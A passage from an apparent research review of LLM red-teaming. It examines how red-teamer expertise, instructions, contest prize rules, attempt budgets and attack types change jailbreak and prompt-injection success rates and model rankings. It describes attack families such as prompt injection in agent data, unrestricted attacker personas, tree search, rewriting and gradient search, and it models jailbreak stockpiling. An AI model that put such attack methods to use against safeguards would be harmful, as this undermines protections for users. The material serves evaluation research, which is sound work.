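*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise at Google DeepMind in which 225 people attacked a chatbot. In part of the exercise, they tried to make it produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular race or gender. Members of the targeted group carried out half of those attacks, and outsiders carried out the other half. Members made the chatbot break the specific rule they had been given in 26% of conversations, and outsiders in 29%. When violations of any rule counted, members succeeded in 41% and outsiders in 35%. Chance could explain both differences.

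Judges from the targeted group said the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of conversations, compared with 39% for outsiders. For hate speech, the gap was wider, at 50% against 41%. In this exercise, lived experience affected what people recognised as harm more clearly than it affected their ability to provoke it. Members of the group may still be modestly better attackers, because a study of this size could easily have missed a true difference of a few percentage points. Kim and colleagues' participants also attacked a stereotype that outsiders may know much less about than they know about American racial stereotypes.

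### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have randomly assigned experts and novices to the same current models. Yu and colleagues compared the two groups on one old model, and Anthropic assigned people at random without knowing their experience. Bozdemir and colleagues had to infer skill from contest performance.

A better experiment would first measure each red-teamer's skill on separate tasks, then randomly assign people to several models, from weak to hardened, with the same goals, pay and number of attempts. Researchers would then compare the experts' advantage in log-odds on each model to test whether it depends on the model.

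Testing whether expertise helps more against hardened models would take a fair amount of data. Suppose novices succeed in 50% of attempts on a weak model and 2% on a hardened one, and being an expert multiplies the odds of success by four on the weak model and by eight on the hardened one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between those multipliers at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,100 attempts by each group on each model, or about 4,500 in all. Most of the uncertainty comes from the novices on the hardened model, who would succeed only about 23 times. Researchers would actually need more attempts than this, because attempts by the same person tend to be similar.

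Even so, Anthropic's crowdworkers made more than eight times as many attempts in 2022, and the prompt injection competition collected about 60 times as many. Finding enough experts and measuring their skill before they start is probably the harder part.

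## How instructions and incentives change what red-teamers find

Two equally skilled red-teamers can get different success rates from the same model if they have different instructions or incentives. The best evidence on instructions comes from experiments by Feffer and colleagues, who used programs as attackers. Evidence on incentives is much more limited, and most of it is contest rules and what participants did under them.

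### What organisers tell red-teamers

Feffer and colleagues found thirteen dimensions in their review of 228 exercises and methods. Five concern the instructions attackers read: how narrowly they name a harm, how long they are, whether they include examples, whether they define harm, and what they allow or forbid. The other eight describe the rest of the exercise, such as who takes part and how long they have. Two exercises that test the same system for the same kind of harm may give attackers almost entirely different instructions.

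Instructions for human red-teamers tend to limit what they can do. One exercise told security professionals not to delete data or take services offline, and one at Meta capped each message at 30 words. Instructions for automated attackers tend to remove limits, often by telling the attacking model to play an expert with no ethical or legal constraints, because it might otherwise refuse to help. A gap between human and automated success rates may therefore come partly from the different instructions.

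Organisers also decide what counts as a success. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how this changed at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference. In 2024 the organisers defined a flaw as behaviour that significantly violated the model card, the document describing how the model should behave. Participants also had to prove that their input was statistically likely to produce the bad output, a stricter requirement than in 2023. A prompt that worked once in 50 tries would probably have counted as a success in 2023 but not in 2024.

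Ongoing reward schemes set similar limits. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* accepts problems that conventional security programmes would reject, but it lists the scenarios it covers, such as attacks that reliably hijack a user's agent. The number of reports in each category partly reflects that list.

### Forty-five sets of instructions

Feffer and colleagues started with five real sets of instructions for human red-teamers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and AISI. They used GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open-weight model, to rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or mental health) at three levels of specificity, which gave 45 sets in total. For physical harm, the broadest version asked for physical harm in general, the middle one for loss of life, and the narrowest added directions for making a particular poison.

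GLM-4.7-Flash then wrote 100 attack prompts from each set and refined them in response to the target's replies, using a standard automated method. The researchers ran 22,500 attacks this way on five open-weight models, and 20,812 produced usable results. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored the replies from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Property of the instructions | Success rate |
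|---|---|
| Worked examples: yes / no | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm: yes / no | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Length: short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Specificity: low / medium / high | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a definition may make the attacker's prompts more likely to trigger a refusal. Short instructions may leave the attacker free to use what it already knows, and long ones may supply useful context, while medium-length ones may do neither. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them.

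The attacker in this experiment also made up its own requests. In HarmBench every attack method works from the same list of goals, but here different instructions led to different goals. Some of the starting prompts were harmless, including one about climate change and one asking for the opening of the US Constitution. A harmless request can't produce a jailbreak, so these prompts lower the success rate without showing anything about the target's safeguards. The results therefore apply most directly to open-ended exercises, such as Anthropic's in 2022, where attackers chose the harm themselves. With a fixed list of goals, the instructions might matter less.

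The findings on examples and definitions rest on five templates, because rewritten templates kept their original examples and definitions. Only the Anthropic and AISI templates had examples, and only the Meta and AISI templates had definitions. Since the AISI template is in both groups, the two averages imply that Anthropic's template succeeded roughly 13 percentage points more often than Meta's. The reason may be Meta's lack of examples, its definitions, its 30-word limit, or its advice to avoid offensive wording. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between templates could explain the apparent effects of examples and definitions.

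The researchers repeated the experiment with an unnamed frontier model writing the instructions and attacks. Success rates rose, and the effects were in the same direction as before. But when the statistical model allowed templates to differ for other reasons, the effects of examples and definitions were not significant (p = 0.08 and 0.18). They became highly significant only without that allowance, when the analysis treated thousands of attacks from five templates as independent evidence about examples and definitions. This makes the result look much more certain than it is. Length and specificity were significant in both analyses.

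Length was the strongest predictor across the five open-weight targets, but it made no detectable difference when the researchers attacked a frontier model (p = 0.33). Success rates on that model were lower, so an effect would have been harder to detect.

### Do instructions matter as much as the model?

To compare the influence of instructions and models, Feffer and colleagues fitted a statistical model that adds up effects on the log-odds scale:

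log-odds of success = effects of the four instruction properties + target effect + harm effect + template effect

The analysis treats the target, the kind of harm and whatever else differed between templates as random effects, which means that it estimates how widely their effects vary. The variance was 0.074 for the target, 0.046 for the kind of harm and 0.021 for the template. The square root of each variance gives the typical size of that effect in log-odds, and exponentiating the result gives the change in odds. A typical change of target multiplies the odds of success by 1.31, a change of harm by 1.24 and a change of template by 1.16. Separately, these changes would raise a success rate of 17% to about 21%, 20% and 19%.

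The researchers conclude that instruction choices explain nearly as much variation in the success rate as the choice of target. For these five targets, that if anything understates the effect of instructions, since the four measured properties account for a further variance of about 0.23, three times as much as the target.

But the targets were unusually alike. Three were Mistral models, two of them versions of the same small model, and the other two were from the GLM family. When the researchers added one frontier model, the variance due to the target rose from 0.074 to 3.035. A typical change of target then multiplied the odds by 5.7, and the target mattered far more than the instructions. The measured effect of the model on a success rate thus depends partly on which models a study includes. Standardising the instructions may matter more to a company choosing between two similar open-weight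 models than to one comparing a weak model with a strong one.

Even for the original five models, the ranking of the variances is uncertain. If the effects are normally distributed, an estimate of 0.074 from five models is compatible with a true variance from about 0.03 to 0.6. The estimate for harm is even less certain because it comes from only three categories.

The whole statistical model explains about a tenth of the variance:

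(0.228 + 0.141) / (0.228 + 0.141 + 3.29) = 0.10

Here 0.228 comes from the four instruction properties and 0.141 is the sum of the three random effects. The 3.29 (π²/3) is a conventional allowance for chance in a yes-or-no outcome. A low figure is normal for this kind of calculation, because even someone who knew the exact probability of success couldn't predict each result. The low figure still means that nobody could use these instruction properties to predict whether a particular attack will work.

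### When instructions change the comparison

If instructions raised or lowered the log-odds equally for every model, they wouldn't affect a comparison between two models tested under the same instructions. The detailed results show that they sometimes do. The clearest case is a comparison of GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, with the oldest Mistral model:

| Instructions ask for | GLM-5.2 | Mistral 7B v0.1 |
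|---|---|---|
| Physical harm in general | 13.9% | 14.3% |
| Loss of life | 5.1% | 18.6% |
| Loss of life, with one named example | 5.3% | 14.3% |
| Harm to autonomy in general | 11.5% | 23.8% |
| Copyright loss | 13.0% | 13.8% |
| Copyright loss, with one named example | 12.9% | 9.7% |

The two models look equally safe when red-teamers are given broad instructions about physical harm, but Mistral looks more than three times as easy to break when the instructions are about loss of life. For autonomy, Mistral instead looks twice as easy to break under the broad instructions and slightly harder to break under the narrowest ones, though chance could explain that last difference.

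Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe physical harm triggers GLM-5.2's refusals and that vaguer requests avoid them. Much of the pattern may also come from the change of topic, since a model can have strong safeguards against helping someone kill and weak ones against copying a novel. Choosing the clearest case also tends to exaggerate an effect. But this is the kind of attacker-by-model interaction that would undermine the view that a success rate mainly measures the model, and it appeared here with the same attacker throughout.

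The researchers overstate their case when they call a success rate "uninterpretable" without the instructions given to red-teamers. Worked examples had the largest effect in the experiment, multiplying the odds of success by about 1.65. An effect of that size would raise the 8% that NIST found for US models to about 13%, still far below the 94% it found for DeepSeek's model. But it could fully explain a gap between 8% in one company's report and 12% in another's.

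It is unknown whether people respond to instructions the way GLM-4.7-Flash did. The researchers present their simulations as a reason to run such a study with people, not as a substitute for one.

### What different kinds of pay reward

No published study appears to have assigned red-teamers' pay at random, so the effect of a bounty on success rates is unknown. Feffer and colleagues left incentives out of their experiment because it had no human attackers. Guo and colleagues used the same bounty scheme for all the paid workers in OpenAI's experiment. Research on how people make decisions with AI help isn't much more systematic about incentives. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of 88 papers in that field, found that researchers set the maximum bonus by rule of thumb.

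Flat pay varies widely. Korean students who attacked chatbots with stereotypes about their universities received $38 each, while security professionals in another exercise received $2,000 for ten hours' work. People on flat pay earn nothing extra by trying harder, so the results depend on their professionalism or interest in the problem. Paying per task, as Anthropic did in its 2022 exercise, rewards people for rushing.

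Prizes reward success, but organisers define success in different ways:

- Finishing near the top. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024) offered $10,000, all of it to the best four teams. A team that expects to finish tenth has no financial reason to continue.
- Being first. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered selected applicants $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that answered all five of its biology questions. Partial successes might earn something, at the company's discretion. This suits a company looking for its worst flaw, but it gives people little reason to find a second one.
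- Brevity. In the human contest run by Nasr and colleagues, the shortest successful prompt on each challenge earned $200, and rivals could "steal" the prize with a shorter one. The overall leaders also won between $250 and $8,000.
- Novelty. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* contest offered four prizes of $250 for the attacks that most impressed a panel of judges.

A prize for brevity can fill a dataset with successes that are weak evidence about the model, because every trimmed version of a working prompt that still works counts as another success. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), which describes an early contest, reports that participants worked hard to shorten their prompts as the deadline approached. Of the 41,596 prompts they submitted, 83.2% succeeded, compared with 7.7% of the 560,161 they tried in the practice area. The higher rate mostly reflects people submitting prompts they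 already expected to work.

In the prompt injection competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, participants could also see how the agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. Their success rate was 3.2% across all attempts but 12.8% across the 67,634 they submitted. The GSMA, the mobile phone industry's trade body, breaks ties in its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* in favour of the participant with the higher share of successful submissions. A participant near the top therefore has a reason to submit only near-certain successes, which would raise the success rate even if the models stayed the same.

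Pay can also change how models rank by changing how long attackers persist. Suppose each attempt has a 4% chance of success against model A and a 2% chance against model B. If attackers make 20 attempts at each goal, they achieve 56% of goals against A and 33% against B. If a large bounty on B persuades them to make 60 attempts at each goal there, they achieve 70% of goals against B. B then looks weaker than A, even though each attempt against B is less likely to succeed. Comparing success rates per attempt would avoid this particular reversal.

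### The Gray Swan and AISI agent challenge

Gray Swan ran a public contest with AISI in March and April 2025. Participants attacked 22 anonymised models acting as agents, such as a medical clerk with access to patient records. They tried to make the agents carry out 44 forbidden behaviours, either by addressing them directly or by hiding instructions in data they read. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded.

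Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* page sets out how participants could earn a share of $171,800. A "break" is a successful attack.

| Prize | Total | How to win it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards | $86,000 | Break the most combinations of model and behaviour |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | Each break earns an equal share |
| First-break bounties | $25,800 | Be first to break a model on all of a wave's behaviours |
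| Over-refusals | $10,000 | Find harmless requests that models refuse |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | Be one of the first 50 newcomers to break a model |

The shared pools paid the same amount for every break, whatever the model, so attackers could earn the most per attempt on the easiest models. The leaderboards gave no extra points for a second break of the same behaviour on the same model, so attackers who wanted to climb had to move on to harder targets. Speed also mattered, because it broke ties and decided the first-break bounties. None of the prizes rewarded originality, except that over-refusals had to be meaningfully different from one another.

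Gray Swan (2025) published the number of attempts ("chats") and breaks for every model. A selection:

| Model | Chats | Breaks | Success rate | Chats per break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 110,089 | 1,613 | 1.47% | 68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 118,905 | 1,918 | 1.61% | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 100,109 | 2,415 | 2.41% | 41 |
| o3 | 13,958 | 349 | 2.50% | 40 |
| Grok 2 | 83,715 | 3,470 | 4.15% | 24 |
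| Llama 3.1 405B | 57,382 | 3,380 | 5.89% | 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76,228 | 4,951 | 6.49% | 15 |

The three Claude Sonnet models were the hardest to break, yet each received between 98,000 and 119,000 chats, compared with 57,000 to 76,000 for the three easiest models. The leaderboard rules probably explain much of this difference, since participants had to keep trying on a hard model until they got their one break. A contest that paid for every success might have drawn more chats to the easier models.

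Dividing breaks by chats adjusts for the number of attempts on each model but not for who made them. If novices gave up on the hardest models, experts made a larger share of the attempts there, and those models look weaker than they are. If experts quickly got their one break on a model and left while novices kept failing, that model looks stronger than it is. Totals for each model don't show which happened.

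Timing could also distort the rates. The organisers added o3 late in the contest, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated its rate. By then participants had spent weeks practising on other models and could immediately try on o3 any technique that had already worked.

According to Gray Swan, 161 people won money, and the top ten shared about $53,700, or 31% of the total. The highest earner among them ranked fourth on the leaderboard, which shows how much the prizes outside the leaderboard mattered.

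The top five red-teamers all finished with exactly 924 breaks. That is 21 times 44, and two of the 22 models joined late, so the five had probably broken every combination open to them. Their ranking depended only on speed. Given enough attempts, these five would have had a success rate of about 100% against every model, and the models differed only in how much work they took to break. That fits the security view that the effort a break takes is more informative than whether one happened.

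### Do real attackers behave like contestants?

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that contests predict how defences will hold up against real attackers better than fixed tests do. Contestants, like real attackers, look for new methods and adapt them to the target. This is a good reason to prefer contests to a stored list of prompts, but contestants and real attackers still differ in their goals and capabilities.

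The Gray Swan leaderboards gave every model and behaviour equal weight. A criminal usually wants one particular thing and can get it from the weakest model that is capable enough, so a low success rate against the strongest model may matter little. Gray Swan also required participants to write every attack by hand and to keep successful ones private until 30 days after the contest, whereas real attackers can automate their work and share it. In these respects, contests may understate the danger.

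In other respects they exaggerate it. Contestants don't risk prosecution. Participants in the later competition could also see the conversation in which their text would appear, and they knew exactly what action they had to trigger. A real attacker would often have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injection, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

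### Attackers who hold back

Real attackers may also save their best methods, a possibility discussed in the essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and block, so someone who expects more capable models soon may prefer to wait and use it when it can do more.

The essay makes this precise with a simple model. Suppose that the chance that an unused jailbreak still works halves every h months. Suppose also that AI capability doubles every τ months, and that each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today. The expected value of waiting Δ months, relative to using it now, is

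U(Δ) = (1 + Δ/τ) × 2^(−Δ/h)

The first factor grows with time and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ

If the result is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once. For τ, the essay uses 4.3 months, a recent estimate by the research organisation METR of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete. With a half-life of 12 months, the attacker should wait about 13 months, which nearly doubles the expected value. With a half-life of less than 3 months, waiting doesn't raise the expected value.

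The result therefore depends heavily on the half-life, which nobody has measured for private jailbreaks. The essay cites a median survival of about five years for unknown flaws in ordinary software, but AI developers replace their models far more often than every five years. Survival probably also varies widely between methods, as it did for the published attacks that Xu and colleagues tested on older and newer models.

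In the model, the attacker must also choose a single moment to use a jailbreak. But someone could use it a few times now, with little risk of discovery, and still have it later. An attacker who needs money this month also won't wait a year for a better return. The essay gives no direct evidence that anyone is stockpiling jailbreaks, though its author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are. The author also expects some skilled attackers to stay away until AI models become more useful to them. If either is true, current tests and incident reports make safeguards look stronger than they are. The ranking of AI models may still be right, unless the hidden methods work much better on some than on others.

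Contestants can have similar reasons to hold back. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's prompt injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026, followed by a three-week bounty with large prizes. The sponsoring companies receive attack data from these contests, so a technique that wins a small prize in one round may no longer work in the next. A participant with an exceptional method might save it for a larger prize, at the risk that someone else finds it first. A prize like OpenAI's $25,000 will attract only people who think their jailbreak is worth less than that if they keep it.

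## How the number of tries and the kind of attack change rates and rankings

More attempts can only raise a best-of-k success rate. How fast it rises depends on how the chance of success varies between goals. This variation differs between attacks and between models, so a ranking at five attempts may not hold at 100. Models can also rank differently under different kinds of attack, even when every attack gets the same number of attempts.

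### Why some rates climb faster than others

For a given single-attempt success rate, extra attempts help most when the attack has the same chance of succeeding on every goal, and not at all when it always succeeds on some goals and never on the rest. Real attacks lie in between. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive a formula that predicts the success rate over many attempts from the results of a few, in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*.

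The derivation starts with a single goal. If each attempt works with probability θ, independently of the others, the goal survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. The share of goals still unbroken after N attempts is the average of (1 − θ)^N over all goals. To calculate it, Feng and colleagues assume that θ follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to

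θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1)

The smaller α is, the more goals have a chance of success very close to zero. Averaging over this distribution gives an exact result, in which Γ is the gamma function, a continuous version of the factorial:

share unbroken = [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+N) / Γ(α+β+N)]

The first bracket doesn't depend on N, so call it C. For large N, the second bracket is close to N^(−α), and therefore

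ASR@N ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

The hardest goals produce the power law in N. After N attempts, the attack has succeeded on nearly all goals whose per-attempt success probability θ is well above 1/N. The remaining goals mostly have θ below about 1/N, and under a Beta distribution the share of such goals shrinks in proportion to N^(−α).

A tester who has already measured the rate at n attempts doesn't need C:

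ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Take an attack that achieves 50% of goals in 100 attempts. If α is 0.4, going to 1,000 attempts multiplies the unbroken half by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4, and the rate rises to about 80%. If α is 0.1, the multiplier is about 0.79, and the rate rises only to about 60%. Reaching 95% would take about 32,000 attempts per goal in the first case and a trillion in the second. (One sentence in the paper has this backwards and links a small α to fast growth, but the equations are clear.)

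### How well the prediction works

Feng and colleagues tested the formula on 159 HarmBench requests, using all 12 combinations of three automated attacks, two older models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. They made 100 attempts at each request and estimated α from the number of successes on each. They then predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts and compared it with the measured rate. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, and the largest was 6.05 points, where they predicted 82.5% and measured 88.6%.

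A more obvious method, which applies the best-of-k formula to each goal's observed success rate, had an average error of 12.04 points. It therefore treats a goal with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible to achieve. But if each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts will all fail and less than a 1% chance that 1,000 will.

These results cover only a tenfold increase in attempts, and the formula assumes that attempts are independent. That assumption is realistic for a program that tries random variations of a request, but much less so for people or for programs that learn from each refusal. Attackers who learn may do better than the formula predicts, while those who lose their accounts after 20 refusals can't make the rest of their attempts.

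The Beta assumption also implies that every goal will eventually be broken with enough tries. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true, and they offer a version of the formula in which a share π of goals is unbreakable, so the success rate levels off at 1 − π.

The Decoder reports prompt injection success rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% against Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. If the chance of success per attempt varies across goals according to a Beta distribution fitted to the first two figures, the predicted rate at 100 attempts is about 85%, far above the measured 63.0%. A cruder model, in which 37% of goals are unbreakable and each attempt at the others has a 7.5% chance of success, fits all three figures almost exactly, giving 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%.

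On that assumption, the rate would never rise above 63%. If the unbroken share instead keeps shrinking by the same factor as it did between 10 and 100 attempts, the rate would reach 79% at 1,000. Both assumptions fit the published results about equally well up to 100 attempts, so a company can't use those results to predict how often a more persistent attacker would succeed.

### Attacks that overtake each other

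An attack that starts with a lower success rate can overtake another if its rate rises faster with more attempts. In Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text of a request started out behind one that uses a specially trained prompt writer. It moved ahead at 15 attempts, and at 1,000 its success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the other attack.

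Nguyen and colleagues produced a larger reversal on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. At first, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of goals, and one that wraps it in a fictional scenario succeeded on 32%. But the rewriting attack ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while the fictional scenario got a single reply. When the researchers cut the rewriting attack to one search and gave the fictional scenario five replies, rewriting fell to 16% and the fictional scenario rose to 66%. The rewriting attack now had fewer starting points as well as fewer attempts, so the experiment can't show how much of its fall came from fewer attempts.

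*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 published attacks the same limit of 100 target calls per request. Each reply from the model under attack counted as one call, including refusals and replies to warm-up attempts. Each attack stopped at its first success. The shared limit removes the kind of mismatch found in the Llama 2 comparison, which compared 392 sampled replies with one.

On Llama 3.1 8B, a tree search succeeded on 60.5% of 200 HarmBench requests after five calls, compared with 43.5% for random variation. After 100 calls, random variation was ahead, with 96.0% to tree search's 91.5%. That gap is only nine requests and could be due to chance, but the ranking reversed in the same way in averages over five models on JailbreakBench. There, tree search led with 36.4% to 27.2% at five calls, the two tied at 30, and random variation led with 78.6% to 71.6% at 100.

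When every attack was given the same number of calls, one that rewrites the request and hides it inside another task still came first at every budget on JailbreakBench, averaging 83.8% after only five calls. Below it, simple methods did surprisingly well. On HarmBench, random variation averaged 81.3% and beat six of the seven attacks that use a language model. A set of eight ready-made templates averaged 90.7%. Some of the advantage that papers report for their own elaborate attacks may therefore come from extra attempts.

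Allowing more calls can also change how models rank. Under random variation, the attack by He and colleagues achieved 96.0% of goals on Llama 3.1 8B and 93.0% on the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Yet it averaged fewer calls per goal on the larger model (23.0 versus 27.4, counting each failed goal as 100 calls). The larger model must therefore have had the higher success rate at some smaller call budget. The final gap is only six goals, but the same pattern appears on JailbreakBench.

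One safety classifier judged all these replies. Its false alarms build up with every extra call, so the rates at 100 calls are probably too high, especially for attacks that needed many calls.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tried a stricter rule that counts a jailbreak only if the judge returns a harmful verdict ten times in a row. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 points, but the three attacks stayed in the same order. The fall disappeared when they set the judge to give the same verdict every time, so it came from randomness in the judge. They used only ten requests, which makes this weak evidence that the stricter rule leaves rankings unchanged.

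### The same two models in opposite order

The results of He et al. also show how much the kind of attack matters when the number of calls is equal. The table gives success rates on HarmBench for five of the 11 attacks. The first four attacks used up to 100 calls, and the templates used eight. The two gpt-oss models are open-weight models from OpenAI.

| Kind of attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o |
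|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | 96.0% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 71.0% | 54.5% |
| A language model revises one prompt | 79.5% | 74.5% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 78.5% |
| Tree search | 91.5% | 94.5% | 58.0% | 22.5% | 85.0% |
| Rewriting inside another task | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| Eight ready-made templates | 95.5% | 96.0% | 89.5% | 83.5% | 89.0% |

Whether GPT-4o or gpt-oss-120b looks safer depends on the kind of attack. Attacks that used only random variation succeeded on 54.5% of requests to GPT-4o and 71.0% of requests to gpt-oss-120b. When a language model revised the prompt instead, the success rates were 78.5% for GPT-4o and 30.5% for gpt-oss-120b. With 200 requests per model, neither gap is plausibly due to chance.

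Whether GPT-4o or gpt-oss-120b is safer depends on the attack (an attacker-by-model interaction), so no single number can describe how much safer one is than the other. Compared with gpt-oss-120b, GPT-4o had about half the odds of being jailbroken by random variation (a log-odds difference of −0.7) but about eight times the odds of being jailbroken by the revised prompts (+2.1).

The split also appeared on JailbreakBench, and again when He and colleagues used a different attacking language model. A possible reason is that the gpt-oss models refuse in very uniform language. He and colleagues suggest this to explain why another attack, which chooses its next strategy based on the target's replies, failed. The same explanation, which nobody has tested, would also fit tree search and prompt revision, since both adapt to replies while random variation ignores them.

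Newer models show interactions just as large. He and colleagues ran some of the attacks on three of them with 100 JailbreakBench requests, up to 20 calls each and a stricter judge:

| Kind of attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| Rewriting inside another task | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| Random variation | 7% | 2% | 12% |

Of the three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro looks by far the safest under tree search but by far the least safe under rewriting. The two attacks have nearly the same average success rate across the models (35.0% and 35.3%), so a difference in overall strength doesn't explain the reversal. Readers would draw opposite conclusions about Gemini depending on which result a company reported, though either report would be honest.

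### Counting computation instead of attempts

Equal numbers of attempts can hide very unequal costs. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure what an attacker spends in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The cost of running a model once is roughly

2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

The comparison covers three attacks, each with up to ten steps per request. The one that uses the least compute picks a ready-made template at random and runs the target once per step. The second adds a language model that revises the prompt. The third, gradient search, uses the target's internals to choose a string of characters, and each step takes about as much compute as 131 short runs of the target, plus the reply. The compute figures for all three attacks include the judge.

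On the base version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, all three attacks achieved every goal within ten steps, so a table of success rates would show no difference between them. But achieving half of the goals took 59.3 trillion operations per request with gradient search, more than six times the 9.2 trillion needed with templates.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that larger models take more computation to break. From the smallest to the largest of three Qwen 2.5 models, the computation needed to achieve half of the goals rose 20-fold for gradient search and 2.8-fold for templates. They conclude that size gives strong protection against attacks that need a lot of computation, but little protection against attacks that don't.

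Most of the 20-fold rise, though, comes from measuring effort in compute. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each run takes about 15 times as much compute. An attack that needed the same number of steps on both models would therefore appear about 15 times harder on the larger one. Success rates after ten steps fell from 99% to 73% under gradient search and from 99% to 94% under templates, which suggests a more modest benefit from size.

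He et al. object to reducing an attack to a single computation figure. Outsiders can't calculate how much computation a closed model uses, because companies don't publish the necessary details. More importantly, different kinds of computation aren't interchangeable for an attacker. Every call to a commercial model risks triggering a rate limit, a warning or an account suspension, whereas the developer can't see work done on the attacker's own machines. Two attacks that use the same amount of computation may therefore carry very different risks of detection.

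Their own counts show a trade-off between calls to the target and calls to the attacker's own language model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack that rewrites requests inside another task passed a 60% success rate with one target call per request, after about 17 calls to the attacker's model, so it suits an attacker who fears detection. Prompt revision needed up to 13 target calls per request but only about seven calls to the attacker's model, which suits an attacker with little computing power.

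One of Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiments supports the objection. They ran gradient search on a model with half a billion parameters and sent the resulting prompts to a different model with 8 billion. The prompts succeeded on 15% of goals against the larger model, although nearly all the computation had gone into attacking the smaller one. A developer who monitored only the traffic to the larger model would have seen very little of the effort.

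Computation is a useful unit because it can be converted into energy or money for given hardware, and it shows how much more work a gradient step takes than a template. Target calls leave out the length of each message, the price per call and the labour of writing templates, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and they haven't applied their method to conversations of several turns. Neither unit includes the human hours that expert testers report. Target calls are probably the better basis for comparing attacks on commercial models, with the attacker's own computation reported alongside.

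### How often the order of models holds

If a rate mainly measures the model, as the first view holds, models should keep their order when the attackers change. The full set of 11 attacks in He and colleagues' study partly supports this view. On HarmBench, gpt-oss-120b had a lower success rate than gpt-oss-20b and the two Llama models under every attack, and a lower rate than GPT-4o under nine of the 11. It therefore ranked as the safest of the five models under most of the attacks. Of the two exceptions, one was random variation and the other a difference of half a point.

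Comparisons between the other models are less reliable. GPT-4o had a higher rate than gpt-oss-20b under five attacks and a lower one under six. Across all five models, the rank correlation between two attacks averages about 0.55. FAR.AI found a far higher correlation, 0.93, between random search and expert guidance, but those two methods built their jailbreaks from the same parts.

Some individual results look odd. One attack achieved none of the 200 HarmBench goals on gpt-oss-120b but 47 of the 100 JailbreakBench goals. Its success may depend heavily on the requests, or one of the runs may have gone wrong, so a ranking based on that attack alone would be risky.

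Ehghaghi and colleagues found more agreement between the model rankings that different attacks produce. For the nine models they attacked directly, the rank correlation on HarmBench is 0.71 between gradient search and prompt revision, 0.89 between prompt revision and templates, and 0.92 between gradient search and templates. Switching the requests from HarmBench to JailbreakBench while keeping the same attacks changed the rankings less, with a correlation of at least 0.91 on every measure they used. Some of the nine models have almost no resistance, which makes the rankings more likely to agree.

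Four of the nine models are versions of Tulu 3 from successive stages of training, and they ranked in the same order under all three attacks. The base version was the easiest to jailbreak, and the version fine-tuned on example answers was the hardest. Two later stages of training then made the model easier to jailbreak.

But the order reversed between Qwen3-4B and a version of it with extra safety training:

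| Kind of attack | Qwen3-4B | With extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 36% | 67% |
| Prompt revision | 98% | 75% |
| Templates | 86% | 83% |

The safety training made prompt revision less successful but gradient search much more successful. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which consisted of attacks in ordinary language, whereas gradient search produces strings that no person would write. If they are right, a developer that trains against one kind of attack and tests with the same kind will overestimate how much safer the model has become.

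In both studies, rankings reversed more often between models with similar overall rates. But wide gaps can also reverse, as in the Gemini result, where the gaps were more than 30 points in one direction and more than 20 in the other. A wide gap under one kind of attack is therefore weaker evidence than a wide gap under several.

### What developers publish

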